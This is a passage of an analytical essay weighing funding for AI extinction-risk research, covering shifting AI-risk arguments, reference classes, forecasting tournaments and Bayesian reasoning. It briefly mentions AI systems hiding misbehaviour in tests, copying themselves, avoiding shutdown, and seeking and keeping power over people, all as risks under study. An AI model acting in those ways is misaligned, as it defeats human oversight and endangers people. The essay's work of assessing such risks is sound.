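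Moving the expected arrival of powerful AI by a few years makes little direct difference to a forecast for 2070. Even if its arrival by then were certain, the product of Carlsmith's probabilities would rise only to 7.9%. The date matters more if an early arrival leaves too little time to learn how to control the AI. Soares thinks it would, and most of his hope for humanity's survival came from the possibility that we have more time than he expects.

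### New reasons for an old conclusion

Sometimes people keep a conclusion but replace the reasons for it. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists, Garfinkel (2018) called this "justification drift" and treated it as a warning sign. He did not claim to have shown that it had happened. But he thought the published case for worrying about AI was thin, and he saw several ways for a community to fool itself: AI was fun to discuss, interest in it had become part of the group's culture, and sceptical experts rarely wrote detailed replies.

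*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) documents one such change. It starts with Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which assumes that one AI system will probably become vastly more capable in a sudden jump. Much of the book's argument rests on that assumption, including the claims that a single system could overpower everybody else, that people could not learn to control such systems by trial and error, and that a system could hide its aims until it was too late to stop it.

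Later writers stopped assuming a sudden jump in AI progress. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that even gradual progress could end with AI systems rather than people determining the future. Others worried about deliberate misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski found that these later arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's and that the dangers unrelated to control were rarely existential in scale.

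The reasons have continued to change. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on …?*, a post on the EA Forum, observes that people who once focused on preventing extinction now often work on dangers humanity would survive, such as an extreme concentration of power. It suggests some good reasons for the shift, including faster AI progress and better prospects for controlling AI, but also allows that the reasons may be social.

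Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, regards such a proliferation of arguments as weak evidence against their quality. The evidence does seem weak. Suppose that people with several good reasons would keep their conclusion 80% of the time after losing one, and that people who had decided in advance would always keep it. Seeing the conclusion survive would then raise the odds of motivated reasoning by only a quarter.

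Defenders of the case for existential risk from AI say it always rested on several arguments. According to *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”*, there are many separate routes to catastrophe, and people had put too much emphasis on one of them. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that much of the apparent shift in the arguments disappears once one distinguishes a sudden jump from progress that is continuous but very fast. Carlsmith, whose report does not depend on a jump, says the basic idea has hardly changed for him: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if they had the wrong objectives, they might have reason to disempower people.

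One way to judge between these accounts is to check whether people became less confident after giving up a premise. If the conclusion depended on a sudden jump in capabilities, people who stopped expecting one should think catastrophe less likely. There is some sign of this. Soares still expects capabilities to rise sharply and puts the risk at 77%, while Carlsmith relies less on such a rise and first put it at 5%, later at over 10%. Someone could hold any of these estimates and still say that "AI risk is important", so agreement with that statement can hide large changes in how likely people think catastrophe is.

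The mix of arguments could also have changed because new people joined the community, without anyone inventing a new reason to replace one that had failed. One reader of Adamczewski's essay thought that some people in 2010 must have worried mainly about misuse, and that they had since joined. Dated writing by the same individuals, before and after they abandoned a premise, would be better evidence of whether people replaced failed reasons than a survey of the whole field.

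As with Karnofsky's perspectives, several arguments give less support if they can all fail for the same reason. If three independent arguments each have a 30% chance of being sound, there is a 66% chance that at least one is. But if all three depend on a premise that has a 30% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is sound can't exceed 30%. The arguments about misuse, war and loss of control all assume that AI will become extremely powerful, though they don't have to assume that it will resist its makers.

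Carlsmith also mentions overhearing someone in 2018 say, in effect, that observations could make them more worried about AI and that only theory could reassure them. But someone whose concern rests on evidence should be able to name an experiment or a few years of events that would reduce it.

These revisions look more like changes to the details of a real worry than attempts to justify a fixed conclusion. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, report that even Garfinkel wanted the field to grow, though he also wanted much better analysis of its arguments. But the donor is choosing a grant, and that choice depends on the specific reasons much more than a broad concern about AI does. If the main danger is war, the money might do more good in diplomacy. If it is a concentration of power, the donor might prefer to support courts or a free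 press. Someone who now sees one of these as the main danger, instead of loss of control, but still recommends the same technical research either has not noticed how much has changed or has other reasons for liking the research.

Garfinkel adds that people may have no chance to steer a technology, even a hugely important one. An Englishman who foresaw the Industrial Revolution in 1780 would have struggled to influence it in any way that would still have visible benefits today.

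### Considerations that reverse the answer

A flaw in the argument for the research could also mean that funding it does harm. Bostrom calls a consideration "crucial" if taking it into account would overturn people's conclusions about where to direct their efforts, and some crucial considerations imply that a project that seemed good is harmful.

Suppose the donor's grant pays for a method that stops AI systems from misbehaving in tests. The method makes safe systems a little easier to build, which lowers the probability of Carlsmith's third premise from 40% to 38%. But it also hides some faults without fixing them, and companies that see clean test results deploy more faulty systems. If that raises the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 65% to 70%, the overall risk rises from 5.1% to 5.3%. The researchers delivered what they promised, but an analysis that stopped at the third premise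 would miss this increase.

Let r be the chance that an overlooked consideration reverses the effect of the research, so that it does as much harm as the donor expected it to do good. The expected benefit is then multiplied by (1 − r) − r, or 1 − 2r. If r is 30%, 40% of the expected benefit remains. A second, independent 30% chance of reversal reduces this to 16% of the original, because two reversals cancel out.

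On these terms, the research has a higher expected value than bednets until r reaches about 49.99%. Just above 50%, the expected benefit becomes an expected harm. A larger future multiplies the harm as much as the good, so its size doesn't help a donor who can't tell whether r is above or below 50%.

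## How base rates and causal models have performed as forecasts

A donor who can't tell whether an argument is flawed can still ask how forecasts built on such arguments have turned out, and whether base rates have done better. Nobody can yet make that comparison for extinction research, but researchers have made it for construction, politics, new technology and the results of trials. Base rates have done much better in some of these fields than in others.

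### Construction and politics

Budgets for large public works are usually too low. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) compare the final costs of roads, railways, bridges and tunnels with the budgets governments had when they decided to build. Of these projects, 86% cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 28%. The first sample had 258 projects, and the results held up as the data grew to 2,062.

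Reference class forecasting uses this record to correct new estimates. If a planner expects a railway to cost $350 million and similar finished projects overran by an average of 28%, the planner raises the budget to $448 million. The correction works whether the original estimate was naive or deliberately low to win approval, but it is right only on average. A few disastrous projects pull the average up, so most projects will need less than the extra 28% and some will need far more.

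Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called the claim that nine in ten projects overrun a "factoid". They objected that the sample was unrepresentative and that overruns should be measured from the budget at the time of contracting, which comes later and gives smaller overruns. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied that governments need an accurate figure when they decide, and that Love's own study of 58 Australian projects had found overruns on 55 of them, even measured from the later budget. The reply is convincing on whether budgets are too low, but there is much less evidence on how accurate budgets become once planners have corrected them. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* does report that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) describes how planners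 have also tended to exaggerate what such projects will achieve, which matters more to a donor.

Base rates have also served political forecasters well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run large tournaments in which people predict events such as elections and wars. The best forecasters start from a base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case, according to *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022). Accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate, as Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) note in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, so their success is not just luck.

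Training can also improve forecasting. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants were randomly assigned either to about half an hour of training or to reading popular articles about forecasting. The trained group did better afterwards by 0.56 standard deviations, which would put its average member ahead of about 71% of the untrained group. The experiment tested the training as a whole, so it can't show how much of the gain came from using base rates.

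### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, March 2022) warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about extinction, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term questions that can stand in for the long-term ones are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger and Tetlock work, nevertheless began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that June. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through four stages over five months, at first alone and later in teams. The organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

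Superforecasters ended with a 0.38% estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and experts ended with 3%, according to figures on the Longterm Wiki. Those forecasts can't be scored yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, including four about what AI would be able to do. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

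| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Rapid improvement in language models was behind all four of these surprises, so they were not independent. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by something like 2.5 to 1. If they had been independent, the ratio would have been about 65 to 1.

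On climate technology the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but only the AI experts were right to. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that people who believe in a technology are more likely to work on it. The AI results also show that sceptics who discount experts' enthusiasm can make less accurate forecasts.

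Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

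The most accurate forecasters did not agree about extinction, so a donor cannot simply adopt their figure. Accuracy on the 38 questions had close to zero correlation with views on each long-term risk. This is limited evidence, because 38 questions only roughly separate good forecasters from slightly better ones. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

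In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and argument to find out why they disagreed. It reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. The two groups could summarize each other's arguments well, and both put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90%. One of the best short-term tests they found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' estimates.

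The worried group was more willing than the sceptics to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. But both groups also drew on precedents, so the dispute was not simply between an argument and a base rate. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

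### Little change or a continuing trend

Expecting the world to stay much as it is and expecting a trend to continue are both outside views. These two forecasts are nearly the same for a country's borders or its death rate, but they differ greatly for AI.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. On 20 April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. A forecaster who expected no change would have predicted 1.5 hours for the end of the year, one who expected a doubling every seven months about 3.4 hours, and one who expected a doubling every four months about 6.4 hours.

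The Forecasting Research Institute put this question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives a median answer of 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 hours for the superforecasters. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model before the survey closed.

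Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, had predicted about six hours. In 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for hype. In October 2026 he scored his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. What the leaders promised in six months typically took six to 18 months.

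Todd's own forecasts often underestimated the speed of progress. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether to extend the new trend or the old one, so he often chose a forecast between the two. He had also measured the trend on the wrong scale. If a score has just gone from 2% to 4%, the equivalent step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. Anyone who extrapolates has to make choices like these, and forecasters often can't tell from the data which choice is right until the outcome is known.

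In mathematics, forecasters also had to predict when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. AI had never solved one, so there was no trend to extend. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and as late as summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters had given it 5% for that year. To do better, a forecaster had to look at a different trend, such as FrontierMath scores, and judge how much skill at problems with known answers would help with unsolved ones. That judgement depends on how mathematical discovery works and could not be read from a base rate. Todd thought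 there might be a large gap between the two kinds of problem.

AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, tells a detailed causal story and would normally count as an inside view. Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts he checked. Overall progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, but the largest AI company was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with the $38 billion the scenario predicted. This accuracy doesn't show that causal stories forecast well in general, because AI 2027 also relied heavily on trends and its most dramatic events were still to come.

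Todd's verdict may not be reliable, because he chose which forecasts to check. They also all cover the same fast 18 months for one technology, so they are closer to a single observation than to dozens. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a milder picture. In a survey about the end of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on one test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking.

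Expecting little change also worked well for the wider economy. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. This matters for extinction risk, which depends more on AI's effects on the world than on its test scores.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend in AI systems' forecasting accuracy and estimated in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that they would match superforecasters in late 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, pointed out in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions scored so far were mostly short-range and rich in data, which gives AI an advantage. By July 2026 the institute judged in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had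 probably caught up. The comparison relied on superforecasts from 2024, and Good Judgment disputes it in *Not So Fast*. If the institute is right, AI caught up slightly earlier than the trend line implied.

Superforecasters have become less sceptical about AI, and their earlier disagreement with experts about how fast it will improve has largely gone. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the expert panel twice rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. If artificial general intelligence arrives this century, superforecasters now expect it in 2047 and experts in 2050.

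### Forecasting what an action will change

Almost all these forecasts are about what will happen, whereas a donor wants to know what difference a grant will make. The economist David Bernard calls these "state" and "impact" forecasts in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a proposal on Manifund, a site that funds research projects. Someone could predict perfectly whether humanity will survive the century without knowing whether $1 million of research would help.

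A conditional forecast comes closer to what the donor needs. In May and June 2026, the expert panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Slowing AI down might reduce the risk by less than the four fifths these figures suggest, because a world with rapid progress might also have fiercer competition between countries or weaker regulation, which slowing the technology might not change.

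Conditional forecasts can make a helpful intervention look harmful. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, or safe, with a 0.1% chance. Extra spending on AI safety would cut the risk by a tenth in either case. Governments notice some warning signs, so they have an 80% chance of spending the money if the world is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is safe. The chance of catastrophe is then 7.2% if they spend the money and 2.1% if they don't. Both forecasts are correct, but someone who took the difference between them to be the effect of the spending would conclude that it more than tripled the risk.

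Researchers have tested how well people forecast impact by asking them to predict the results of trials. DellaVigna and Vivalt's *Forecasting Social Science* (2025) covers 53,298 forecasts about 100 projects, 66 of which had results. People overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger. Expertise in the subject did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. In another study, behavioural scientists did no better than crude rules, such as assuming that an intervention has no effect, and even the most experienced overestimated nudges. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, people stayed too optimistic after learning that a pilot had found no effect, and self-declared experts were the most stubborn.

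Bernard tested longer-range forecasts by having 511 people make 25,980 predictions about seven trials that had tracked effects for at least five years. Experienced forecasters gave better ranges than academics, though their central guesses were no closer to the truth, and every group was overconfident, as he told Manifund. Neither the forecasters nor the academics consistently beat simple benchmarks. Some participants, chosen at random, received advice on good forecasting or extra details about the programme and its setting, but neither measurably improved their accuracy. A short lesson had improved geopolitical forecasts, so skill at one kind of forecasting may not carry over to the other.

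AI has recently done much better. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, and asked for the size of each effect. She used only studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast, a crude base rate, gave a median error of 0.082. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. For five of the six models she tested, the 80% ranges contained between 75% and 83% of results.

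This is probably the best evidence so far that the details of a case can improve on a base rate when forecasting an action's effect. It doesn't show that causal reasoning alone produced the improvement, because the models had also learned from an enormous number of past studies. Vivalt tried instructing the models to build a reference class and, separately, to think through different scenarios, but neither instruction changed the results much. The studies were also well suited to forecasting, because they had detailed registered plans, and studies with longer descriptions tended to be easier to predict. A grant for extinction research usually has neither a precise plan nor thousands of similar trials behind it.

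AI is weaker on other conditional questions. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. The experts suggested estimating causal effects by having an AI make a separate forecast for every combination of the relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team. In the safety spending example, the AI would compare spending with no spending separately in the dangerous world and the safe one, which gives the correct reduction of a tenth. This method works only if the forecaster has thought of the facts that matter.

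Nobody can replay history to check such answers, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and see what follows. This should show whether an AI can tell causes from correlations, at least in a world with fixed rules.

### How accuracy falls with time

Most of the scored forecasts cover a few months or years, while the benefits claimed for extinction research extend over a million years or more. Bernard tried to measure how quickly forecasts get worse as the time horizon grows in Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*.

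He used eight trials of programmes such as cash grants, psychotherapy and deworming, which had followed people for five to 20 years. He made his forecasts with a statistical method that uses data on other people to estimate what a programme's early effects, such as more schooling, usually lead to later. On average, the method slightly underestimated the benefits, whereas people tend to overestimate them.

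Comparing short-range with long-range forecasts can mislead, because people may attempt long-range forecasts only on easy questions. Bernard therefore compared forecasts of the same result made from different starting points, such as predicting the effect of deworming on income after ten years from either the first two years of data or the first six. The average squared error grew by only 0.0009 for each extra year of forecast range, and the data are consistent with no growth.

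He then put this into the same kind of model that Karnofsky used, with a prior centred on zero. If V is the variance of the prior and the variance of the error grows by c each year, a forecast for t years ahead keeps a share of its value equal to

V / (V + ct).

Bernard estimated V at 0.054 from the trials' results, which implies that a forecast keeps 75% of its value at 20 years and half at 60. If the error keeps growing at the same rate, an assumption he calls heroic, the share falls to 10% after 561 years and 1% after 6,168. The 10% mark could come after 68 years if the error's growth speeds up, or after 13,276 years if it slows down.

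The donor can apply this to the million lives, which are spread evenly over a million years under Greaves and MacAskill's smallest population estimate. Shrinking each year's benefit by Bernard's formula leaves a total of about 600 lives, still more than the 240 from bednets. The total is about 40 lives with the faster-growing error and about 16,000 with the slower-growing one. Twenty years of data cannot show which curve is right, or therefore whether the research would save more lives than the bednets.

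The model may also be the wrong one for extinction. It predicts the benefit in each future year separately, as one might for the effect of deworming on income. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that supporters of extinction research usually have in mind instead a short period of danger followed by a long and much safer one. If they are right, the donor mainly has to forecast what the grant will do in the next few decades and how long the safety would last afterwards. Bernard thinks that kind of model would be much harder to estimate from data.

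## When a base rate should override an argument

Base rates have been more reliable than detailed reasoning in some fields and less reliable in others, so a donor needs a way to tell which to trust in a given case. "The outside view", which people often invoke to settle the matter, now refers to several methods of very different quality.

### What people call the outside view

Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, complained in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) that people used the phrase to mean many different things. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he had heard people use it for extending a trend, drawing an analogy with a past event or two, deferring to experts or markets, adjusting a forecast for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. His lists of things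 people called the outside view and things they called the inside view both included Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines.

Kokotajlo thinks each of these methods is useful in some cases, but he objects to people treating the experimental support for reference classes as support for all of them. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes an experiment in which people who had planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were only asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. This result supports asking oneself what happened last year, but not trusting a feeling that an argument is weird.

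How far to trust the other methods depends on things that such experiments did not test. A trend is a good guide as long as its causes continue. Experts deserve more deference in fields where they regularly find out whether they were right. An analogy with a single case can suggest a possibility but gives hardly any idea of how likely it is. Suspicion of strange ideas is reasonable where similar ideas have a known record. People can dismiss a street flyer about a secret quantum cure for cancer because such flyers are nearly always wrong, but nobody has a comparable record for strange arguments by careful people.

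In later reviews of Kokotajlo's post, two readers defended the broader term "outside view". One had kept using it because it helps to distinguish arguments that rely on patterns from "inside" arguments, which rely on claims about how something works. The other noted that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", and thought it was enough to ask speakers what they mean. Kokotajlo replied that he had seen no good evidence that the features the "outside" methods share make them reliable. The readers seem right that the methods resemble one another, but a donor who hears that extinction research looks poor "on the outside view" still has to find out whether the speaker is relying on a dataset or a hunch.

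### One claim, three base rates

Even a forecaster who uses only reference classes has to choose one, because every case belongs to many. One example is the claim that an advanced technology will cause human extinction this century. Narayanan and Kapoor think no suitable class exists for extinction from AI, but people on both sides of the debate have proposed some.

Past predictions of doom have all failed, as sceptics like to point out, but that record does not imply that the next one has zero probability. The usual correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next prediction comes true is then 1/(n + 2). That is about 1% if sceptics can list 100 failed predictions, and about 0.1% if they can list 1,000.

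The record of extinction predictions can't contain a success, because nobody would be left to record one. Imagine 1,000 worlds whose inhabitants hear ten predictions of extinction, each with a 10% chance of coming true. About 350 of the worlds survive, and historians in each of them find that all ten predictions failed, just as they would have if the predictions had been baseless. More worlds survive when the danger is low, and philosophers disagree about whether survivors may treat their own survival as evidence of safety, but the record of failed predictions adds nothing to that evidence. A donor can learn more from past predictions of disasters that would have left survivors, such as mass famines, because people could have seen them come true.

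Biologists can observe the extinction of other species, which gives a base rate for our own. Greaves and MacAskill start from the average mammalian species' lifespan of a million years, which implies about one chance in 10,000 of extinction per century. But no other mammal has built nuclear weapons or AI. People who worry about AI tend to prefer a narrower class, species that met a much more intelligent competitor, which would give a far higher rate. Much of their disagreement with sceptics is about whether humans facing AI belong in that class.

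A third option is to look at transformative technologies. If only farming and industry have changed human life as much as advanced AI might, the record is no extinctions in two cases, and Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance that the next such technology will cause one. The rule would give the same chance that it will make everyone immortal, because with so few cases the answer comes almost entirely from the imaginary success that the rule adds to the record. Adding 18 lesser inventions, such as printing and electricity, would lower the extinction estimate to about 5%.

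| Reference class | Record | Chance of extinction | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of doom | None right in 100 (supposed) | 1% | How the predicted disaster would happen; successes that nobody could record |
| Mammalian species | One extinction per million years | 0.01% a century | Dangers that a species creates for itself; humans' unusual resilience |
| Transformative technologies | No extinctions in two cases | 25% | Differences between the technologies; nearly everything else, given two cases |

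The highest of these rates is 2,500 times the lowest. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, posted to a futurist mailing list, Hanson (2005) proposed another class, made up of predictions of events that the predictor considered unprecedented. Someone could count how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who picks this class already has a good idea of what the count will show, and asked why Hanson had not used predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson answered that detailed forecasts are so often bad that even a crude comparison is usually a big improvement. That may be true for planners who would otherwise consult no record, but it is less help to a donor who has several crude comparisons that disagree this much.

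Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem also affects people who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief rather than as frequencies. They still have to decide which facts about a case should shape their belief. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that the problem shrinks for people who make many predictions at once. An insurer, for instance, can see which way of grouping drivers best predicts next year's accidents. But they concede that purely statistical tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case, which is what human extinction would be.

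### A base rate for something that has never happened

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) of Open Philanthropy tried to improve on Laplace's rule for the related question of when AI will be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and has heard only how much effort the field has made and that it has not yet succeeded.

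Applied to 64 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of success by 2036. Davidson rejects this because the rule also implies that the researchers of 1956 had an even chance of succeeding in their first year. He replaces that even chance with a much smaller one, 1/X. In the simplest version of his model, each year of failure adds one to X, and after n failures the chance of success within the next m years is

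m / (X + n + m − 1).

With X at 300, n at 64 and m at 16, the result is 16/379, or about 4%.

Davidson used four reference classes to choose X:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build suggest a first-year chance between 1 in 300 and 1 in 50. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and made some allowance for the failures that such a list omits.
- Technologies that researchers are trying to build today suggest a chance below 1 in 100. With anything higher, the same method would predict more breakthroughs in the next decade than he finds believable.
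- Developments that transformed work and society suggest a chance below 1 in 130, if there have been two of them.
- Famous mathematical conjectures suggest about 1 in 170, because that is how often mathematicians have resolved one in any given year.

The conjectures supplied the best data, but Davidson thought they were the least relevant of the four. He gave most weight to the ambitious technologies and settled on about 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Counting effort in calendar years gave 4%. Counting it in researcher-years gave 8%, and counting it in computing power gave 15%, because both were growing fast. His overall estimate was 8%, and other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

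One commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to the method, called the method useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" and no one could sensibly give that trial a probability. Davidson argues that the trials need not be real, since they are only a convenient way to generate a spread of possible dates. That seems right, but the choice of X still depends on judgement, and X affects the answer more than anything else.

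The model is more useful for showing how little we can conclude from the early failures. Sixty-four years without success lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so anyone who thought in 2021 that success by 2036 was much less likely than 5% must have had some other reason for pessimism, such as a belief that the problem would take many centuries. But six more years without success lower the chance for 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%, even though AI improved enormously in those years. The calendar version of the model doesn't count partial progress, which is why Davidson offered his figures only as a starting point, to be adjusted in light of other evidence.

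### When the record should win

The case for letting a base rate override an argument is strongest when the base rate comes from many cases produced by much the same process. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls. His test is whether the new case differs from the old ones by no more than they differ from each other. The next railway usually meets this test. Its planners may have excellent reasons to think it will stay within budget, but so did the planners of earlier railways, and the record of overruns already reflects how reliable such reasons are. Human extinction fails the test for all three classes in the table.

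The case for overriding an argument is also stronger when rival reference classes give similar base rates. A critic of the Israeli textbook committee could have looked at other curriculum teams, at academic textbooks generally, or at the members' own past projects. If all three had pointed to a delay of several years, nobody could have accused the critic of picking a class to suit the conclusion. Such agreement means little, however, if the classes consist largely of the same cases. The best political forecasters do well even though they have many classes to choose from for each question, perhaps because the sensible choices usually give similar answers in politics.

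A base rate should sometimes override an argument mainly because the argument is weak. An argument is only as strong as its least certain necessary step, and if nobody has tested that step, even a rough track record may be better evidence. In the case for the donor's research grant, that step is the guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. A record of how often research programmes have changed what governments or companies do would be a poor match for AI safety, but it would at least contain some facts about what research achieves.

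### When the argument should win

Before July 1969 nobody had landed on the Moon, so forecasters had no record of crewed landings to use. But engineers had already flown the rocket and tested the lander in lunar orbit. When people have tested the parts of a mechanism, an argument based on it can justify confidence in something that has never happened. The tests need to cover the doubtful parts, though. For example, evidence that AI systems can write software does not show that they would seek power or that people would fail to stop them.

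An argument also deserves more trust if a prediction based on it proves correct where the base rate was wrong. The two must have disagreed before the results were known, since anyone can fit an argument to known results. For example, AI experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and the results favoured the experts' view by a modest 2.5 to 1 or so. But this supports only the part of the argument that led to the prediction, because someone who expected fast progress and no catastrophe would have done just as well.

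The third reason to set a base rate aside is that a known cause of the outcome has changed. Davidson's figure for conjectures, for example, came from a time when only people solved them. At 1 in 170 a year, a list of 4,000 open problems would yield about 24 solutions annually. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, given about 4,000 problems, had produced results on 372 of them within weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Some of these problems may have been easier than the famous conjectures in Davidson's data, but experts had tried and failed to solve many of them for decades. Although the old rate was accurate for human mathematicians, it was no help in predicting what the model would do.

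People often abuse this exception. Hanson recalls the investors who believed that the old rules did not apply to internet companies. A donor should therefore ask whether anyone has observed the change, and whether there is independent evidence that it affects the outcome. In mathematics there was such evidence, because AI scores on very hard problems had been climbing for two years. Even then, a changed cause shows only that the old rate is unreliable, not what the new rate is.

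By these standards, neither the base rate nor the argument overrides the other on extinction from AI, so the donor has to combine them. The base rate is poor because there are few similar cases, the rates from the candidate classes differ by a factor of 2,500, and no other species has built machines that can out-think it at so many tasks. But the argument is also uncertain, since its crucial steps, that AI systems would seek power and succeed in keeping it, remain largely untested.

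### How strong an argument has to be

Bayes's rule shows how to combine them. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the argument = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing an argument this good if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing one this good if the claim is false. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and a probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. To move someone from 1% to 50%, an argument this good must be 99 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false.

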